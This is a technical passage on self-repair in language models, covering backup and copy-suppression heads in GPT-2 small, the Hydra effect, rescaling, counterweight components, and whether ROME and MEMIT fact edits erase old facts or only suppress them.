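$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39 per cent of the sum, which runs over all heads after the name movers. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the contribution of 10.7 becomes positive after the ablation. If the head only stopped suppressing "Mary", its contribution would be zero. It may suppress "John" instead, which also raises the margin.

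Backup heads work differently. They raise the logit of the name they attend to, but they attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. Without the name movers, they attend more to Mary and copy the name more strongly. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary", most of the backups hardly changed, so something else that the name movers write seems to normally limit their copying.

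It is not clear why models develop either kind of head. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a cause. This training technique switches off random parts of a network, which trains the network to work without them. However, McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the part of the repair that comes from copy suppression.

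Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps and found that the output of the known backups rose almost linearly. Cutting the name movers' output by 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent increased the backups' output by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 per cent. These results fit the view, described earlier, that compensation is a standing coefficient. They show no threshold at which the backups switch on, although the word "backup" suggests a head that stays idle until the main heads fail.

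### Why one-at-a-time searches miss backups

Backup head 10.6 contributes 0.07 logits directly to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. A search that ablates one head at a time tests 10.6 only with the name movers in place, when removing it makes almost no difference.

Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour does not help identify the backup heads either. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without backups or negative name movers, and its margin was within 0.1 logits of the full model's. The margin of their complete 26-head circuit differed from the full model's by 0.46 logits, so there was no reason to include the backups by this test.

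They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the two margins. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the margins should stay close whichever heads are removed. For the 26-head circuit, they stayed close when the removed heads were random or formed a whole group, such as the name movers. But an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the margins differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 per cent of the intact margin. So the circuit, even with its eight backup heads, omits parts of the model that can perform the task.

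### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues find OR gates by looking for connections that denoising detects and noising misses. With noising alone, the search order can determine which input to an OR gate ends up in the circuit.

The comparison works only if both searches keep about the same number of connections. If one circuit were much larger, it would include additive connections that the other search had cut, and the comparison would misclassify them.

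They tested this on the name task in GPT-2 small with three existing search methods. As expected, removing one connection from a supposed OR gate changed the output little. The inputs to each OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role in the 2022 circuit, while AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of equal size found with noising alone.

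The combined search also gave more consistent results. With a method that learns which connections to keep, two circuits of 1,000 connections found by noising alone differed by about 90 more connections than two found with both kinds of patching. However, the combined circuits did not reproduce the intact model's output any better, and Chen and colleagues regard their contribution as largely theoretical.

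Denoising may also miss the backup heads that contribute least on the clean prompt. It works well for duplicates that are both active on that prompt, but head 10.6 contributes only 0.07 logits there, so copying its clean activation should restore very little. An experimenter has to remove the heads that suppress such a head to see its full effect.

### Conditional co-ablation

In Gong and colleagues' *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the analyst supplies a set $S$ of main heads, here the three name movers, and the method ranks the other 141 heads as possible backups.

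1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record its logits at the position of the answer.
2. Ablate each of the 141 heads alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the three name movers together and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With the name movers still ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn and record the change from the second baseline.
5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

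For a head $u$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

where $\delta_u$ is the change in logits from step 2 and $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the change from step 4. The size of a change $v$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2$$

with $p_i$ the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $\bar v$ the average of $v$ weighted by those probabilities. Changes to plausible next tokens therefore count for more, and adding the same amount to every logit counts for nothing, because it would not alter the probabilities. The method needs no correct answers, only prompts.

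The subtraction singles out backup heads. A head scores 0 if ablating it has the same effect with or without the name movers, whether the size of that effect is 2 or 0. A head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 when the name movers are removed scores 0.8.

Gong and colleagues compare the ranking with the eight backups from 2022, using a measure called AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup:

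$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{8 \times 133}\sum_{b}\sum_{o}\mathbf{1}[s_b > s_o]$$

Here $s$ is a head's score, $b$ runs over the 8 backups, $o$ runs over the 133 other heads, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ablating heads one at a time gives 0.603, so about 53 of the 133 other heads rank above a typical backup. Conditional co-ablation gives 0.941, which lowers that number to about 8.

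| Way of ranking the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| **Conditional co-ablation** | **0.941** |
| Attention to the correct name in the intact model | 0.96 |
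| Growth in direct contribution once the name movers are gone | 0.971 |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.94 is real, but it makes the problem look harder than it was. The low starting figure is partly due to zero ablation. With mean ablation, single removals reach 0.753 and conditional co-ablation reaches 0.974. Two methods that don't remove any heads, correlation and attention to the correct name, do about as well. The attention method requires the analyst to know what a name mover looks like, but the correlation method needs only the same three heads that conditional co-ablation starts from.

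The labels are also imperfect. The last method in the table ranks first partly because Wang and colleagues identified the backups in much the same way. Backups are rare, so a method can have a high AUC and still place other heads near the top of its list. The last method's first eight choices include only four of the eight known backups, and its first twenty include six.

Better evidence comes from testing what the chosen heads do. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not compensate. Freezing the known backups lowered the logit margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the first eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation between samples. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation therefore contribute to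 the repair. But freezing the eight heads chosen by correlation lowered the margin by 1.97, so conditional co-ablation did not find the set that mattered most in this test.

They argue that their set is nevertheless a closer match for the known backups. Ablating it along with the name movers gave a margin 0.99 logits away from the margin when the known backups were ablated instead, compared with 1.79 for the correlation set. But eight random heads were only 1.24 away, and the intact model's whole margin is 2.57, so the match is not close on this measure. The match is better on the full distribution of next tokens, where the method's choices came much nearer to the known backups than random heads did.

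The results depend heavily on the starting set. Gong and colleagues tried 16 wrong sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in effect on the output and depth in the model. These sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40. The correct three heads gave 0.94, which fell to 0.74 when four irrelevant heads were added. An editor who wants to remove a behaviour along with its backups must therefore first identify the main heads correctly. The editor can then add the backups to the set and search again, since removing them may expose others.

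### Other models and other tasks

GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, and there is less evidence of similar backup heads in other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads that write the answer, but some of them attended to neither name. Copy suppression also appears in GPT-2 medium, where the two heads that showed it most clearly were among the three that most lowered the correct name's score.

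In twelve further cases, covering four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared their score with the repair each head carried, measured by freezing that head. The two agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also used the method to complete a circuit for copying repeated text in eight other models. The heads it selected beat random heads in all eight, but beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

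A model can complete names without many interchangeable heads. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* studies the same task in a recurrent model, which carries information forward through an internal state and has no attention heads. It presents evidence that layer 39 is a key bottleneck. If so, editing that layer is much more likely to stop the behaviour than removing three heads from GPT-2 small.

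Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, provide another comparison, using a task with no single correct answer. They looked for the circuit that makes a model predict a living agent in some sentences and not in others. For example, a person is likely after "The victim was examined by the", but after "The victim was blinded by the", the next noun could well be a thing. They measured the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus that of about 450 nouns for things, in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

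Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections in each model by a gradient-based estimate of importance. They then took the smallest set that recovered 85 per cent of the difference between the two sentences when they copied its activations from one run into the other. This set contained only 1.74 per cent of the connections in Qwen 3 4B, but 7 to 13 per cent in the other three models. The important components were mostly MLP layers, from the first layer to the middle and later ones. The circuits were rather different across models, but repeating the search within a model on new samples of sentences gave largely the same connections.

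Punzo and colleagues report that these circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, and that removing random connections does not cause comparable damage. If that is right, the rest of each model cannot fully replace the circuit, whereas GPT-2 small compensates for the loss of its name movers. This may be because those three heads are a small part of the name circuit, while Punzo and colleagues removed connections throughout the model, possibly including many that would otherwise have compensated.

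Their result also applies to a narrow set of sentences, all built on one template. The researchers searched only on pairs that the model already handled correctly, 45 to 50 per cent of the total. The circuits transferred unevenly to related tests of animacy, so removing a circuit could stop the behaviour in these sentences but leave it partly intact in others.

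## Self-repair measured across layers and models

The experiments on names and animacy used sentences built from templates, so they do not show how common self-repair is more broadly. Two broader studies measured it, one by removing whole layers while a 7-billion-parameter model recalled facts, and the other by removing single heads while several models processed ordinary text. Both found self-repair, but it was usually partial, and on ordinary text it varied widely from one token to the next. Some of it came from a rescaling step at the end of the model, not from another component compensating for the removed part.

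### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, which has 32 layers, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They applied resample ablation to one attention layer or one MLP layer at a time, at the last token. They used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation because results varied considerably between them. They measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

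Ablating a layer should lower the leading token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove input that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than that. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, removing an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many late MLP layers, which had been lowering the leading token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation.

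To add up these responses, McGrath and colleagues defined a compensatory effect. For an ablation of the attention in layer $k$, it is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\left(\text{DE}'_{a^l} - \text{DE}_{a^l}\right) + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\left(\text{DE}'_{m^l} - \text{DE}_{m^l}\right)$$

Here DE is the amount a layer's output adds directly to the logit, and the prime marks its value after the ablation. The first sum covers later attention layers, $a^l$, and the second covers MLP layers, $m^l$, starting with layer $k$ because its MLP comes after the ablated attention. Suppose the ablated layer had added 2 to the logit. If a later attention layer then adds 0.8 more and the later MLP layers subtract 0.6 less, the compensatory effect is 1.4, and the logit falls by only 0.6.

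The response was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. It was most regular at layer 23, where a straight line relating the compensatory effect to the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the logit it restored. At every layer past layer 13, the slope was less than 1, so the later layers restored less than the ablation had removed.

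Attention accounted for a larger part of the response to early ablations, but at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers that subtracted less. The Hydra name, which suggests attention taking over, therefore suits some layers better than others. Compensation was harder to see in the earliest layers, which work through later layers and so have almost no direct effect to restore, and in the last layers, which have few components after them that could respond.

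### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a small part of what a model reads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on text from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. They tested several Pythia and GPT-2 models and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens for each. They calculated self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect:

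$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7, the result is −0.2, which means that later components made the loss worse. Rushing and Nanda call that breakage and do not count it as repair.

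Because most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In every model family they tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount.

The averages hide large differences between tokens. When a head was removed, the model could lose nearly all of that head's contribution on one token and almost none on another. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had significant direct effects that did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda reject any rule of the form "late heads are repaired by 70 per cent".

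This is hard to reconcile with the orderly response at layer 23 of Chinchilla, but two differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. A whole layer combines many heads, and factual prompts resemble one another more than random passages do. Both would tend to smooth out the variation that single heads show on ordinary text. The noisier result is more relevant to someone editing a model, because users' prompts are more varied than the 1,209 factual prompts used with Chinchilla.

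### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair occurs even when no component comes after the ablated head. It comes from the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by its overall size, $S$. Removing a head often reduces $S$, because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Dividing by a smaller $S$ then increases everything that remains.

Let $r$ be the final stream and $w$ the direction that corresponds to the correct token, so that the logit is $r \cdot w / S$. The ablation changes the stream by $h$ and the scaling factor to $S'$. With the direct effect measured at the original scale, the new logit is

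$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + h)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right)$$

Subtracting the original logit gives the formula of Rushing and Nanda:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the gain from enlarging the existing logit, and the second is the lost direct effect, enlarged by the same ratio. For a logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the gain is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the loss is 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21, and the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have returned, although no other component has changed its output.

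The rescaling also raises the logits of rival tokens. If a rival has a logit of 5, and the head contributed nothing to it, the rival rises to 5.1. The correct token's lead falls from 10 to 9.69, so the rescaling repairs 0.19 of the lead. More importantly, multiplying every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the final rescaling can raise the probability of the leading token but can't restore a behaviour that depends on which token leads.

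In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising it too. Pythia's attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so the rescaling was the only step after that head that could change in response to the ablation.

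Rushing and Nanda's estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30 per cent is very rough. For each token, they divided the repair from rescaling by the head's direct effect, then limited the ratio to between 0 and 100 per cent because the averages were meaningless otherwise. The result is a share of the direct effect, though elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. They also acknowledge another possible reading, in which rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect in about 30 per cent of cases.

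### Neurons that stop erasing

Smaller models also have MLP layers that lower the leading token's logit, like those in Chinchilla, and Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. These neurons partly cancel what an earlier head adds, as the copy-suppressing heads do in the name task, and they subtract less when that head is removed.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. Roughly 40 per cent of the layer's neurons also changed by small amounts, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

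An experimenter could in principle freeze the responding neurons at their original outputs, so that they kept subtracting and the ablation had its full effect. But different neurons respond on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

### Possible causes

Self-repair has no obvious use, since nobody removes a model's heads in normal operation. Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout causes backup heads, and dropout may strengthen self-repair in models that use it. But self-repair does not require dropout, because Chinchilla 7B still compensates even though its training used no form of dropout.

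McGrath and colleagues suggest a related cause, which they call natural dropout. If gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training, a model that can work around the damage will have a lower loss while the component is broken. They offer this as a conjecture, without direct evidence. To test it, researchers would have to find such breakages during training and show that compensation develops in response.

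Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing, and a later head does the task.

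Some preliminary evidence fits the idea of a completion signal. Adding a head's output back into its own input made some heads contribute less, and for one head in GPT-2 Medium the reduction grew in proportion to the amount added. Other heads contributed more, which fits the idea less well. In the name task, backup heads began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text when every other head is intact.

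Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis. Induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, although this observation is anecdotal. Previous-token heads are also a weak test, because they work mainly by supplying information to later heads and the measure covers only direct effects. Some circuits consist of specialised sequential steps that later layers could not easily repeat. Iterative inference may therefore explain compensation in some tasks and be irrelevant to others.

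Fine-tuning can increase self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 name-completion sentences. After three passes through the data, the average logit margin between the correct and incorrect names rose from about 3.6 to 11.6. Self-repair after the removal of one name mover, head 9.9, grew roughly in proportion to training time until it shifted abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but describe this part of the work as an initial investigation.

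The increase does not show that the model learned to repair a larger share of the damage. Training also strengthened head 9.9, so later components would restore more logits even if they always restored the same fraction of its effect. Rescaling would also contribute, since a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.07 logits to a margin of 3.6 and 0.23 to a margin of 11.6. Chhabra and colleagues also found that training strengthened the heads that suppress the correct name, which leaves more suppression to release when the name mover is removed. Their training reinforced the behaviour, so it gives no direct evidence about training meant to remove a behaviour.

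### When the choice of replacement decides the answer

All these explanations assume that self-repair is a real property of the model. Rushing and Nanda warn that some of it may be a by-product of ablation, which can put the model into states that no real input could produce. Zero ablation is the most likely to do this. They recommend avoiding it or freezing the final scaling factor during the ablation.

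An informal 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows that the measured effect of removing an attention head can depend heavily on what replaces its output. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and chose a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, but replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7 per cent. The two results suggest opposite conclusions about whether head 3 drives the feature.

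Ablating head 6 with either method reduced another feature by about 30 per cent. The disagreement over head 3 comes from one layer of one model, and the experiment did not include resample ablation. The mean-ablation result also does not explain where the first feature comes from. Many heads could each contribute a little, or backup heads could replace the one removed.

The choice of ablation method can also change which components seem most important. Li and Janson compared several methods on the name task against a more carefully matched ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a similar prompt with different names. The component ranking from this matched ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 with the ranking from using the constant that did the least harm. An editor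 who chooses heads by zero ablation may therefore choose different heads from one who uses a better-matched replacement.

### Compensation as opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* explains both why methods disagree and why repair appears to occur. Its four main models judge whether statements are true or false, and each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the attribute it asserts. In each model, the paper identifies a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that carry 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. It then sets the core to different activations and measures how later components respond.

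Suppose a core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on the statement shown and $a(x')$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then delivers the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement is present, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement. For example, if the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, so doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement produce activations of 6, 4 and 2. The common ablation methods apply very different doses in this example.

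| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation, with an average of 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resample from another true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from another false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation here does more than delete the signal. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement, and on the false statement, it doubles the original signal. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but it can be far from neutral when the contrast between two statements is small, because the formula divides by that contrast. In the paper's data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

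The effect of resample ablation varies from one draw to the next. When the replacements come equally from true and false statements, about half of them leave the signal nearly unchanged and the other half nearly reverse it. This may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. However, they drew replacements from ordinary text, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not repeat their experiment.

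To measure the response, the paper gives a later component its activation from the partner statement and records how much the margin between the right and wrong verdicts falls. The core stays at the chosen dose in both runs. For doses between −1 and 1, the component's contribution follows a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because its support for the verdict rises as the core's signal falls. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the signal on.

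Of the 81 later components tested, mostly single MLP neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The paper selected components whose output favours or suppresses words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range.

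In GPT-2 small's name task, the paper varied two of the name movers and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest. Two backup heads showed no measurable response. The intervention gradually swapped one name for the other, so the name movers were still copying a name, and the experiment could miss a head that responds only when copying stops.

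The paper also finds that rescaling explains at most 4.5 per cent of the audited responses. This is compatible with the larger estimate from Rushing and Nanda, because setting a head to zero often shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping one natural activation for another need not.

The evidence for counterweights is good within this range of doses, but the claim that they explain self-repair in general goes beyond what the experiments show. The main results come from one kind of judgement at one token. The response levels off outside the range where the line fits, and all the successful predictions lie inside that range, so other smooth curves might also fit. A component that stays inactive until an ablation triggers it would not follow the line, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out such components elsewhere.

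### What this changes for an editor

What the editor does next depends on whether later components were already opposing the behaviour or have just begun to support it. Calling the response a counterweight does not change how much behaviour an edit removes.

In two simplified cases with additive contributions, the core contributes 4 logits and the later component has a slope of −2.8. The later component is an eraser in one case and a backup in the other.

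| Later component | Its contribution in the intact model | Its contribution after core removal | Total before removal | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser ($\text{own}_r = 0$) | −2.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Backup ($\text{own}_r = 2.8$) | 0 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |

An experimenter would record the same loss of 1.2 logits and the same self-repair of 2.8 logits in both cases. After removing the core, removing the eraser too would have no effect, because it has already stopped contributing. Removing only the eraser would strengthen the behaviour by 2.8 logits. Removing the backup after the core would eliminate the remaining 2.8 logits. An editor therefore needs to know how much each component contributes after the first edit, and the size of the change in its contribution is a poor guide to this.

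The model's weights can help narrow the search. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compares the direction the core writes with the directions each later component reads. The strength of this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope across models. The alignment does not reveal the slope's sign, so the editor still has to intervene to tell counterweights from relays.

The dose measure also shows that a fixed replacement, which sets a core neuron to the same value on every prompt, can remove the information that neuron carries about the verdict. Later components still receive information by other routes, sometimes a substantial amount. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even giving the core neuron its value from the opposite statement left 47 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Part of that remainder reflects counterweights weakening, but routes that bypass the core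 also help the model keep giving the right verdict.

The paper conjectures, without testing either case, that the same process explains why refusal partly recovers after researchers ablate the direction associated with it, and why models can relearn behaviour that training had removed. Anyone applying the account to refusal would first have to find counterweights there and measure what they still contribute after the ablation.

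## Edited facts that the model can still recall

In the Hydra effect, later layers restore part of a factual answer after an experimenter removes one layer. If a model can recall a fact by several routes, changing the weights of a single layer should not replace it. Yet a small change to one weight matrix can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They argue that such an edit suppresses the old fact but leaves it in the model.

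### Writing a new fact into the weights

The best-known editing method came from an attempt to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of denoising called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "Space Needle", then restored the clean activations at one place at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 of those points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

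Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject, and tested this with an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a lookup table. The input is a key $k$ that identifies the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value that carries what the layer recalls about that subject. An edit has three steps.

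1. Average the layer's key over 50 short texts that end with the subject, which gives $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the whole model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. A penalty discourages other changes to how the model describes the subject.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now returns $v_*$.

The third step uses the formula

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

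where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Other keys change in proportion to their overlap with $k_*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key at right angles to $k_*$ keeps its old value, while one with an overlap of 0.6 receives 60 per cent of the change.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which can write many facts at once and spreads each change roughly evenly over several MLP layers. Both methods edit the model's weights rather than intervening at inference time.

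ROME works well by the usual tests. Across 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one every time, and on 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should stay the same, the correct answer was more probable than the false one on 75.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

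On average, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of storage. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether the match also held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

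They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default, the score's correlation with the tracing result was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 per cent.

These figures are less striking than they look, because there was little variation to explain. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly its failure at the last layer. But tracing also added little on rephrased prompts, where scores varied more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance there, and tracing added 2.4 points. Tracing was no more useful when Hase and colleagues tried to lower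 the probability of the correct answer without inserting a new one, and it did not help for the 74 facts that seemed to be stored in only a few layers.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from earlier or later layers. A plausible reason is that ROME's second step, the search for $v_*$, runs the rest of the model with its other routes active, so it can keep adjusting the value until the model gives the new answer despite them. Removing a component involves no such adjustment.

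Suppose that four routes each add 2 logits to "radium" after "Marie Curie discovered", and an editor wants the model to answer "krypton".

| Change | Logit of "radium" | Logit of "krypton" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | Radium |
| Remove one route | 6 | 0 | Radium |
| Add 12 logits to "krypton" | 8 | 12 | Krypton |
| Add 12 logits, then block 9 of them | 8 | 3 | Radium |
| Remove all four routes | 0 | 0 | Neither |

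Adding a strong signal changes the answer, unlike removing one route, but it leaves all four routes working. Only the intervention in the last row erases the fact. ROME does slightly more than the intervention in the third row, since it also replaces what the edited layer recalled about the subject. To tell an override from an erasure, an experimenter has to block the added signal and see whether the old answer returns.

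### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 (3B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, in which each zero deletes the weight at that position. For ROME they used 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, and required one mask to work for all of them. Training minimised

$$\beta\,\text{KL} + \max(0,\; d - 0.10) + \max\left(0,\; 3 - \log\frac{P(\text{old answer})}{P(\text{new answer})}\right)$$

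The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the unedited model. The second penalizes deleting more than a tenth of the weights, where $d$ is the share deleted. The third becomes zero once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

They then applied the mask to held-out edits, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. They counted an edit as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one. The last column shows a stricter measure, how often the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

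| Method and model | Weights deleted | Old answer ahead before mask | Old answer ahead after mask | Same top prediction as unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% | 60% |

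MEMIT edits several layers, and the percentage deleted is for one of them. The mask also reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama-3.2 when the facts involved kinds of relation absent from the mask's training.

This is good evidence that most edits leave the old fact in the model. A fixed mask cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions it was never trained on, so they must come from the model. It is less clear which part of the model supplies them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that ROME edits a layer by adding a matrix to the original one. A mask that disrupts the added matrix may let the edited layer recall the old fact on its own. The experiment also does not show why the mask failed to reverse 18 to 32 per cent of edits. Those old facts may be gone, or the mask may be incomplete.

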